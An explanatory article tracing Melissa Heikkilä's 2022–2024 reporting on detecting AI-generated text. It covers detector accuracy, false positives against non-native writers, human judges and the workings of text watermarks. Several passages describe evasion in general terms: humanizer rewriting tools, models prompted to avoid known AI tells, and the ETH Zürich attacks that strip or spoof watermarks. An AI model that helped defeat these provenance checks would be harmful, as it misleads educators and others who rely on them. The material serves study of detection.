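# Melissa Heikkilä on detecting AI-generated text and watermarking

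## Heikkilä's reporting from 2022 to 2024 and the problem it covered

AI text detection means trying to determine whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It became a public concern after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within weeks, more than a million people had used it, including some students who used it to write their essays. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated text and code, and the news site CNET had to correct articles that a machine had written.

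Melissa Heikkilä reported on the search for a remedy. She had covered AI policy at Politico and worked at The Economist before she joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022, where she became senior reporter for AI. She moved to the Financial Times as its AI correspondent on 27 January 2025, as Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent* announced. Her main pieces on detection and labelling, all for MIT Technology Review, were these:

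- 19 December 2022, *How to spot AI-generated text*: the available tools cannot keep up with ChatGPT, and readers will have to learn the signs for themselves.
- December 2022, an edition of her newsletter, The Algorithm: AI text will find its way into the training data of later models and pollute them.
- 27 January 2023, *A watermark for chatbots can spot text written by an AI*: researchers at the University of Maryland can hide a pattern in a model's choice of words that software then finds with near certainty.
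- February 2023, *Why detecting AI-generated text is so difficult*: no tool is ever likely to identify AI text with complete certainty.
- 29 August 2023, on Google DeepMind's watermarking tool for AI-generated images: the company launches SynthID, at first only for customers of its image generator Imagen.
- 13 February 2024, *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news*: the industry's labelling schemes are far from foolproof and much better than nothing.
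- 29 March 2024, *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*: attackers can strip a text watermark or copy it onto other text.
- June 2024, on a watermark for AI-generated speech that Meta had built.
- 22 July 2024, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed*: a point-by-point check on the companies' voluntary pledges to the White House.
- October 2024, on Google DeepMind's release of SynthID-Text, its watermark for text, as open-source software.

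### How a language model writes

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. *How ChatGPT Could Embed a 'Watermark' in the Text It Generates*, an article on the site of the AI research institute TRAILS, explains that at each step the model scores every candidate by how likely it is to come next, then picks a high-scoring one.

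Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and suppose there are only three candidates: "cup" with a score of 3, "pot" with 2 and "sink" with 1. (A real vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens.) The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise the number e to the power of each score and divide by the total:

P(token) = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all candidates)

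The three powers are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 30.2, gives "cup" a probability of 67%, "pot" 24% and "sink" 9%. The program picks one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Developers set these scores by training the model on enormous quantities of human writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whichever token the human author wrote next. If people follow those six words with "cup" 67% of the time, the model should give "cup" a probability of 67%. Muhammad Abdul-Mageed, who studies natural-language processing at the University of British Columbia, told Heikkilä in February 2023 that AI text is hard to detect because the model is mimicking text that humans created. If a model matched human frequencies in every context, its text would be statistically identical to human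 text, and anyone judging by the words alone would be guessing.

Real systems miss that target, and detection relies on the difference. Many of them choose the most likely token more often than people do. A program that always took the top candidate would write "cup" every time. A person who took the top candidate 67% of the time would do so at twenty such points in a row in only about one in 3,500 passages. A run of twenty is therefore strong evidence of a machine, but a single top choice is hardly evidence at all, so short texts are much harder to judge than long ones. Daphne Ippolito, then a senior research scientist at Google Brain, told Heikkilä for the December 2022 feature that, with enough text, an easy cue is that the word "the" appears too often.

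### The arms race and the snowball

That feature ends with Heikkilä's verdict: "It's an arms race—and right now, we're losing." Her reasons were practical. Researchers had built most of the existing tools on GPT-2, a model from 2019, or on even older models. The tools worked best on long passages, but chatbots and email assistants mostly produce short ones. Using a large model as a detector also required powerful computers and a level of access that the companies refused to give. Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, had studied the detection of GPT-2's output while at OpenAI, and told her that detection gets harder as models get bigger. Two months later, Abdul-Mageed also described the problem as an arms race. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, published that September, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) did not expect the detectors to win.

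This argument combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that detection tools lag behind because each new model outdates the tools that people built for the last. Developers can shorten that lag by retraining their tools. The second is that as models get better at imitating human writing, the difference between AI and human text disappears for good. But after the imitation stage, companies train chatbots further to give answers that users rate highly, which tends to leave a recognisable style. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily harder to detect, although Heikkilä's sources in 2022 had good reason to expect it would be.

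In the December 2022 newsletter, Heikkilä also described a longer-term problem, "a snowball of bullshit". Companies train models on text scraped from the internet, including falsehoods. The models repeat the falsehoods fluently, people post the results, and companies scrape those to train the next, more convincing model. Ippolito expected text guaranteed to be human-written to become steadily harder to find, and asked whether developers needed to train on the entire internet when they could filter it for quality. The Maryland researchers shared the worry and gave it as one reason for building a watermark. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer (2023) called synthetic data often inferior to human content and wanted to keep it out of training sets.

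Heikkilä described a mechanism here but gave no measurements. Later models are plainly more capable than those of 2022, which counts against the crudest reading, that each generation is worse than the one before, but doesn't settle whether the web itself is becoming less accurate or less varied. For years nobody even knew how much of the web was written by machines. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this by running a detector on a representative sample of websites published between 2022 and 2025, drawn from the Internet Archive. The detector's mistakes carry over into any such estimate, so measuring how much AI-generated text has polluted the web depends on how reliably that text can be detected.

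### Three approaches

Detectors, such as GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier of early 2023, are software that uses only the words of a text to estimate whether AI wrote it. They can check text from any source without anyone's cooperation, but they can only return a likelihood. A detector can flag human writing as AI-written (a false positive) or let AI text pass as human (a false negative), and reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

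A company can instead mark text as its model writes it. A watermark is a hidden signal added to text, images or audio during generation that software can later find. The Maryland scheme and SynthID-Text both work on text. Fortune's *How can you tell if AI wrote something* (2025) describes this as a shift from detection to verification, since the checker uses a secret key from the vendor, not just the words. This makes checking dependent on the vendor, and text without a watermark may come from a person or from a model whose owner never installed one.

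The remaining approach attaches a record of origin, called provenance metadata, to the file without changing the content. The main industry standard for this is C2PA, which uses cryptography to encode where content came from and who or what made it. Its developers compare it to a nutrition label. In her February 2024 newsletter, Heikkilä points out that a screenshot of an image does not keep the metadata. Text also loses its metadata when someone copies a paragraph into an email, so C2PA matters mostly for images, video and audio.

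### How well people can tell

Heikkilä's 2022 feature cited two studies suggesting that people are poor at detecting AI-generated text. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people considered fake news articles by GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. This measures detection only indirectly, because a reader can find an article credible without asking who wrote it. The other study, which addressed detection more directly, found that untrained people identified text by GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, no better than chance.

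Ippolito thought practice would help. She had built a game to test how many sentences a computer could produce before a player noticed, and found that players gradually improved. They learned to catch implausible statements, such as a claim that a cup of coffee takes 60 minutes to make. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a similar game, in which players marked where a passage switched to generated text. Players scored significantly better than chance, according to the university's engineering school. But they may still have been wrong much of the time, and readers who learned to spot errors like the coffee claim were learning the faults of models that have since been replaced.

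Much stronger evidence came from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025). For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, they hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each of the five experiments used 30 articles from American publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American, and 30 that a model had written to the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the readers judged whether a human or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

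Four of the nine rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. On the first batch they caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The other five, who regularly used such models for writing and editing, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Only these five took part in the later experiments, in which Russell and colleagues made the task harder. The table compares their majority vote with the worst individual results in each batch.

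| AI articles written by | AI articles caught by majority vote | Lowest individual catch rate | Highest individual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 86.7% | 10% |
| o1-Pro | 96.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known signs of AI | 100% | 0% | 23.3% |

The majority of the five readers never flagged a human article as AI-generated, and their only error in 300 articles was missing one written by AI. Of the automatic detectors compared, only Pangram, a commercial one, did as well. For the last batch, the researchers had paid the readers to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past anyone following it.

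Voting explains much of this. If five readers each independently miss 7.3% of AI articles, three or more will miss the same article only about 0.35% of the time. The readers did look for different things. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded like speech. A single reader, such as a teacher judging a suspicious essay alone, is much less reliable, as the right-hand columns show.

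The researchers found one excellent reader in their first group and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the study shows that some heavy users are this good, but not that heavy users in general are. It also covered only professionally edited articles in American English and models from 2024. Still, the results suggest that AI text had become indistinguishable from human writing only to people who didn't know what to look for.

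The five readers mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53.1% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (35.9%), grammar and punctuation (24.8%) and originality (23.7%). The inexperienced readers had treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Even that knowledge sometimes misleads them, since people write "crucial" too. The five readers cited vocabulary in 31% of the explanations behind their false positives.

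Ippolito told Heikkilä in 2022 that a typo is "a really good indicator that it was human written", because language models very rarely make one. She was right, but readers tended to assume the reverse. In a study that Ippolito and colleagues at Google published in 2019, participants took clean text for human work. Inexperienced readers in a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues also expected people to write more correct sentences than models, while the experienced readers agreed with Ippolito.

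The tip about typos works only if people don't add them on purpose. Suppose that 40% of human texts of some kind contain a typo and 2% of AI texts do. A typo is then twenty times as likely in a human text, which makes it excellent evidence of a human writer. But if one in five people who pass off AI text as their own add a typo, by hand or by asking the model for one, the AI figure rises to almost 22%, and a typo is less than twice as likely in a human text. Even if nobody adds typos, their absence is weak evidence of AI, because 60% of human texts would have none, against 98% of AI texts. Relying on it penalises careful writers and anyone with a spell-checker.

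The incentive to add mistakes has grown. Max Spero, who runs Pangram and so has a commercial interest, told the journalist Derek Thompson in The Ringer's *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet. Can We Save It* (2026) that good writing used to look like a sign of effort but now makes him wonder whether a machine produced it. Russell and colleagues did not test planted typos, but casual wording, a related trick, misled one of their five experienced readers. This reader had caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, and in the second and third never mentioned how formal or casual the writing was. The next batch came from o1-Pro, which often used contractions and colloquialisms. The reader took these, and words like "just" and "actually", as signs of a human author, and caught 16.7% of the model's articles and none after it was instructed to avoid sounding like AI.

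## Detectors that judge the text alone

A detector calculates a score from a passage's words and flags the passage if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives. In her December 2022 feature for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä described three ways to calculate the score.

### Counting features

The simplest detectors measure features such as how often common words appear, how much sentence length varies and where punctuation falls. A developer compares these features in texts known to be written by humans or machines, and gives more weight to the ones that best distinguish the two. The developer needs samples of a model's output, but not access to the model itself.

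The method is unreliable on short texts. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the words in human writing and 6% in a model's. In 100 words, the expected counts are five and six, but chance alone commonly moves the count by two. In 10,000 words, they are 500 and 600, and chance moves the count by only about 22. The counts are also specific to the models studied. Ippolito's point about "the" came from research published in 2019, and newer models may not show the same pattern.

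### Measuring surprise

Other detectors use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The detector runs the text through a model and looks up the probability (p) that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and its cube root, the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests machine writing, since models favour likely tokens.

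GLTR, a tool from researchers at Harvard and IBM, highlights predictable words and leaves the judgement to the reader. GPTZero gave a verdict, based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the words are, and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. The product may have changed since. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes an early-2026 version as a trained neural classifier, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, still attributed the verdicts of a May 2026 version to perplexity and burstiness.

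Ideally the probabilities would come from the model suspected of writing the text, but companies rarely give outsiders that access, so detectors use an older or smaller model. Phrasing that is highly probable under a new model may be improbable under the substitute, and so look human. Users can also make text harder to detect by asking for less predictable words. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then told it to "elevate" them with literary language. The highest detection rate among seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

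Human writing can also be predictable, and text on some subjects is harder to predict no matter who writes it. Binoculars, an open-source detector that Russell and colleagues included in their comparison, is designed to correct for this using two models. It compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model.

### Training a classifier

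The remaining method is to retrain a language model on texts labelled "human" or "AI". The model scores a text, and a training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This is repeated many times. Nobody has to specify which clues distinguish AI text from human text, but this also makes it hard to explain why the classifier flagged a particular essay.

OpenAI released a classifier of this kind on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained it on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic and set the threshold high to avoid flagging human writing. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI writing and still wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. Jan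 Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told reporters that it "will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023). In her February newsletter for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä called it "woefully unreliable".

On its validation set, OpenAI's classifier rated a randomly chosen AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human text 97% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*. On the challenge set, the figure fell to 66%; guessing would give 50%. OpenAI warned that such classifiers can be extremely confident in wrong answers about text unlike their training data. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

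### What a flag is worth, and a second opinion

Suppose a school uses OpenAI's classifier to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. At OpenAI's error rates, the classifier would correctly flag 26 of the AI essays and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 human ones. A flag would therefore raise the chance that an essay is AI-written from 10% to only 24%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to only 8%.

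The proportion depends heavily on how much AI text there is. If 500 of the essays were AI-written, the same classifier would produce 130 correct flags and 45 false ones. In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram made the same argument about a rival's 9.24% false positive rate, saying that most flags will be wrong where most documents are human-written.

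Heikkilä relayed Abdul-Mageed's advice to get a second or even a third opinion, as with a medical diagnosis. If the school added a second detector with the same error rates, and the two erred independently, they would agree in flagging about seven AI essays and seven human ones, so about half of the shared flags would be false. Requiring a third such detector to agree would cut the false share to about a quarter, but would catch fewer than two of the 100 AI essays. If the school instead acted on a flag from any of the three, it would catch about 60 AI essays and wrongly accuse 222 students.

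Real detectors do worse than this because they share their errors. Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written as practice for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these human-written essays as AI-generated. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven should have agreed on about three essays at most, but they agreed on 18. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest, so a second detector was mostly measuring the same property again. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described a teacher who ran every essay through five detectors and concluded that the effort might be futile.

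A second opinion helps more when it draws on different evidence. Quill.org, an education non-profit that withdrew its own detector in 2023, recommended looking at a document's version history. Taylor Hahn, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, asked for a student's working materials after Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking service, labelled more than 90% of the student's paper AI-generated. Hahn told The Markup that the student immediately produced drafts and highlighted PDFs (*AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating*, 2023).

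### Non-native writers

The same seven detectors wrongly flagged only about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. To test whether vocabulary explained the gap, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choice sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, so machine editing made the essays more likely to pass as human. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The experiment is good evidence about those detectors, most of which used GPT-2, but the sample was small and the two groups of students wrote different kinds of essay.

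Turnitin, which was not among the seven, objected that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words. Turnitin's *New research* reported the company's own test of up to 2,000 texts for each combination of language background and length. At 300 words or more, the gap between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. Between 150 and 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate exceeded the company's 1% target. Turnitin had already raised its minimum length to 300 words. Liang told The Markup that outsiders needed to evaluate the tool. Turnitin's product chief, Annie Chechitelli, acknowledged that the tool learns to treat more complex writing as more likely to be human.

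Pangram accepted that detectors that use perplexity and burstiness have this bias, but its own detector uses neither. The mechanism also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that text by non-native writers of Czech was less predictable than text by native writers, the reverse of the English result.

HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a case in which the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a student's complaint. The ombudsman found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. This finding concerns the university's procedure and doesn't measure Turnitin's accuracy.

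### Fourteen tools and 54 documents

The broadest early test came from Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. Nine researchers each prepared six documents: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and machine-translated, and four from ChatGPT, of which they left two unchanged, edited one by hand and put one through a paraphrasing tool. They ran all 54 documents through 14 detectors, including Turnitin, GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier.

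Averaged over three ways of scoring partly correct answers, accuracy was 96% on texts people wrote in English and 74% on unedited ChatGPT text. Swapping some words in the ChatGPT text for synonyms or reordering parts of its sentences lowered accuracy to 42%. With no credit for partly correct answers, the tools identified 15% of the paraphrased texts. Accuracy on human-written texts was about 20 percentage points lower if they had been machine-translated.

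The 96% figure provides limited reassurance. One tool, Content at Scale, got every human text right but every AI text wrong. Each tool was also tested on only nine human texts originally written in English, so even a perfect result was compatible with a false positive rate above 25%. The test showed that light editing could help AI text evade detection, but it was too small to show which tools were safe to use on students.

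MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023) covered the study, but Heikkilä's colleague Rhiannon Williams, who signed the newsletter that carried the story, appears to have written it. Weber-Wulff told the magazine that "these tools don't work". Compilatio, which makes one of the tools, replied that its software only flags suspect passages for teachers to investigate. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland thought many of the tools were inaccurate but "not all a complete disaster", and said Turnitin had some accuracy with a fairly low false positive rate.

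### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

In December 2022 Heikkilä called the available tools "woefully inadequate against ChatGPT", and the 2023 tests supported her assessment. That description no longer fits the best commercial detectors when they judge a few hundred words of undisguised model output, but it still fits when someone has put the text through the right evasion tool.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and novels, and on matching passages written by four AI models. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed at most 2.9%. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4. An open-source detector trained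 on GPT-2's output, the kind of tool Heikkilä had written about, flagged 95% of the human passages.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated 2022. Three recent models wrote the AI passages, some from a short prompt and others from five samples of an author's work and an instruction to imitate the style.

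| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Style imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

A detector that makes no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. At that rate, the school with 900 human essays would get a false flag in about one batch out of six, instead of 81 in every batch. But Pangram passed many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The share depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten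 them. The arms race Heikkilä described continues, but it now mostly leads to missed AI text rather than false accusations.

It is also unclear what counts as an error when AI has rewritten a person's text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from published articles and improve the prose of existing ones. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. When the model had only reworked the author's own abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Those flags would be correct at a university that bans AI but false accusations at one that allows help with language. Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but their prompt asked for rewriting rather than grammar correction, so the figures do not cover text in which AI only fixed mistakes.

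Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such cases, but treating it as proof of AI use is risky. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but false positives rose sharply when "mixed" also counted as AI use. Turnitin reports a percentage instead. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) describes a researcher's test of Turnitin on 81 essays. The tool flagged no fully human essay, but it often overstated small amounts of AI text and understated large ones. Turnitin replied that real submissions might differ from artificially mixed ones and that a score should start a conversation.

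Detectors' largest weakness is still text that has been deliberately disguised. "Humanizers" are programs that rewrite AI text to get past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas tested one called StealthGPT in 2025, GPTZero missed around half or more of the rewritten texts in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Karr and colleagues used another, Undetectable AI, on their abstracts in 2026. Both detectors missed more than 96% of them, so checking one detector's results with the other would have helped little. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense.

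General-purpose models can now also serve as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they had near-zero false positive rates on 9,687 human-written documents. Sol, an OpenAI model, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

Even so, a flag does not prove that an individual used AI. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram labelled part of one of his old posts 100% AI-written with high confidence, although he says that no language model wrote or edited it. Pangram's Max Spero told Gizmodo that he doubts detectors will ever reach 100% accuracy. Heikkilä wrote the same in February 2023.

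## Watermarks hidden in generated text

A watermark deliberately adds a difference between AI and human writing, so identifying AI text doesn't depend only on existing differences, as it does with detectors. The University of Maryland researchers whose work Heikkilä covered in January 2023 watermarked text from OPT-6.7B, an open-source model made by Meta, and could then identify that text with "near certainty".

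### Green and red tokens

The Maryland method splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model generates each token, and makes the green tokens more likely. Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, gave Heikkilä the example of the word "beautiful", after which "flower" might be green and "orchid" red, so the model would be more likely to choose "flower".

The split looks random, but software has to be able to reproduce it later. Kirchenbauer describes the procedure for each new token:

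1. A fixed formula turns the previous token into a number.
2. That number sets the starting point of a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into green and red. The same previous token always produces the same split.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

If only "pot" is green in the earlier example, "She poured the tea into the", a bonus of 2 raises its score from 2 to 4 and its probability from 24% to 71%. The probability of "cup" falls from 67% to 26%. A reader wouldn't notice, because people pour tea into pots too.

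The bonus matters much less when one token is far more likely than the rest. In Kirchenbauer's example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If "Obama" has a probability of 99% and is red, and every alternative is green, a bonus of 2 lowers its probability only to 93%. A simpler version of the method bans red tokens, so the model would have to write some other name.

### Counting the green tokens

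The checker doesn't need the language model, only the rule for making the lists. Software recreates the list for each position in the text and counts how many tokens are green. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a writer who knows nothing about the lists should use green tokens about that often. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

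The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what would be expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100, give or take about 7.1. If 180 are green, z is 80 / 7.1, or about 11.3. Kirchenbauer suggests a threshold of 4, which a text of this length reaches with 129 green tokens. About one in 30,000 human-written texts would pass it by chance.

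That error rate comes from the randomness of the lists, so it should be the same for a novelist and for a student writing in a second language. No detector that judges style can provide this consistency. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, which is false if a text repeats the same phrase many times.

Kirchenbauer tested the method mainly on a smaller Meta model, OPT-1.3B, which continued news articles for 200 tokens. With half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z-score of about 8.4. The test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 passages, and no run at any setting produced more than one false positive. Most of the missed passages were ones where few next words were likely, such as near-copies of articles the model had memorised.

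So "near certainty" fairly described the detection of unaltered text from a model whose developer had installed the watermark. Heikkilä made clear in the same article that the developer had to install it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also told her it was unclear how the method would work on other models, such as ChatGPT, which was larger than the one the researchers had tested.

### Would changing half the words remove it?

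Goldstein told Heikkilä that someone would have to change about half the words in a passage to remove the watermark. The test above can be used to check this.

Whether a token counts as green depends on the token itself and the one before it, so the signal remains only where both are unchanged. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, about a quarter of adjacent pairs stay intact. In the 200-token passage with 180 green tokens, about 50 positions keep their original 90% green rate and contribute 45 green tokens, while the other 150 fall to a 50% rate and contribute 75. The expected total is 120, which lowers the z-score to about 2.8, below the threshold of 4.

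Goldstein's figure is therefore right for this passage, but it varies between texts. A typical passage from Kirchenbauer's experiment, with about 160 green tokens, would fall below the threshold after random changes to about 31% of its tokens. A 1,000-token text that was originally 90% green would still have a z of 6.3 after random changes to half its tokens. Someone who knew the lists could choose more effective changes, and Kirchenbauer estimates that they would need to alter only about a quarter of a long text.

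Kirchenbauer also had another language model replace words in the watermarked passages. Replacing 10% of the words barely affected detection. Replacing 30% weakened it considerably but tripled the text's perplexity, a sign that the writing had become worse.

People who want to hide a machine's work are more likely to rewrite whole sentences. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers who did not know the lists to do this to remove the watermark. The researchers could still usually detect it after about 800 tokens, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, because people who paraphrase keep some of the original phrases.

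A weak watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because the evidence accumulates. The half-replaced passage above was 60% green, which is too little to pass the test in 200 tokens, but 400 tokens at the same rate would raise z to 4. But 400 tokens is around 300 English words, longer than most emails or social media posts.

Machine paraphrasing also weakened the signal without erasing it. Before paraphrasing, a watermarked text scored higher than an unwatermarked one more than 99.9% of the time. After GPT-3.5 rewrote passages of about 200 tokens, the figure was still above 85%, which is well above chance but too low to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

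Solaiman thought in 2023 that the average person would probably be unable to tamper with this kind of watermark, though she added that "it's dangerous to underestimate high schoolers".

### The ETH Zürich attacks

In March 2024, Heikkilä reported that researchers at ETH Zürich had attacked five watermarks that use green lists. They removed the watermark from AI text about 85% of the time and spoofed it about 80% of the time. Spoofing means producing text with a watermark it should not have, so that the text is blamed on the wrong source.

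Spoofing undermines the phrase "near certainty" more than removal does. The z-test only rules out coincidence. If someone deliberately fills a text with green tokens, the test correctly shows that the count is extremely unlikely to be chance, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model wrote the text. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this, since a forger can aim for a higher score. Removal causes the opposite error, because a determined and skilled person can make generated text pass as unwatermarked. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that such a person didn't use the model.

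Both success rates come from specialists who set out to defeat the watermarks, so they don't show how often ordinary users would try or succeed. Soheil Feizi, who runs the Reliable AI Lab at the University of Maryland and had also found watermarks vulnerable to spoofing, told Heikkilä that the Zürich results showed that the problem also affected the most advanced chatbots then in use. He urged caution about deploying the detection tools on a large scale.

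Nikola Jovanović, one of the Zürich researchers, nevertheless considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI-generated content. "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," he told Heikkilä. That depends on how the watermark is used. A company filtering AI text out of its training data can tolerate some stripped or forged watermarks because no single document matters much, but a university can't tolerate them when deciding whether to punish a student.

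### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind began watermarking text in its Gemini chatbot in May 2024. In October it published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and released the software. Heikkilä covered the release that month. Google's *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* offered the software to all developers, including through Hugging Face.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament instead of using a green list, as *MirrorMark* (2026) describes. The model first draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities: two for one round, four for two rounds, eight for three. It can draw the same token more than once. A secret key and the preceding tokens, generally four according to *Watermarking* (2026), then determine every token's score for each round. In the standard version, the score is 0 or 1 with equal chance, according to *Every Bit,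 Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). In each round, the program pairs the remaining candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair. The last one left becomes the next token.

Suppose the model draws "cup" and "pot" as candidates for where to pour the tea. The key gives "cup" a 0 and "pot" a 1, so the program writes "pot". After a different run of words, "cup" might score higher. Because the key gives each token the higher score equally often, "cup" is still chosen 67% of the time overall. The Maryland bonus, by contrast, changes the probabilities.

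*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that this guarantee covers one response at a time. If many people ask the same question under the same key, their answers will be more alike than they otherwise would be. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does distort the probabilities, to make detection easier.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the scores of its tokens and averages them. The average should be 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. Later rounds add less evidence because the surviving candidates are increasingly alike. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a version of the detector that gives those rounds less weight.

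### Why facts carry little signal

With one round and two candidates, the expected score is easy to work out. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both score 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's expected score is therefore 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, there is nothing to choose between, and the expected score stays at 0.5. So:

expected score = 0.5 + 0.25 × (chance that the two candidates differ)

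For the tea sentence, the candidates differ about 49% of the time, and the expected score is 0.62. For a factual answer where one token has a probability of 99%, they differ about 2% of the time, and the expected score is about 0.505.

That gap greatly affects how much text the detector needs. For the watermark to stand out from chance as clearly as a z-score of 4, the text would need 64 tokens if the two candidates differed at every token, but about 160,000, longer than most novels, if the model were 99% certain of every token. Extra rounds reduce both numbers, but they don't help where the model has only one possible token.

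Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) acknowledged this weakness, giving as examples a question about the capital of France and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. It also said that the watermark withstood cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that a thorough rewrite or a translation could greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

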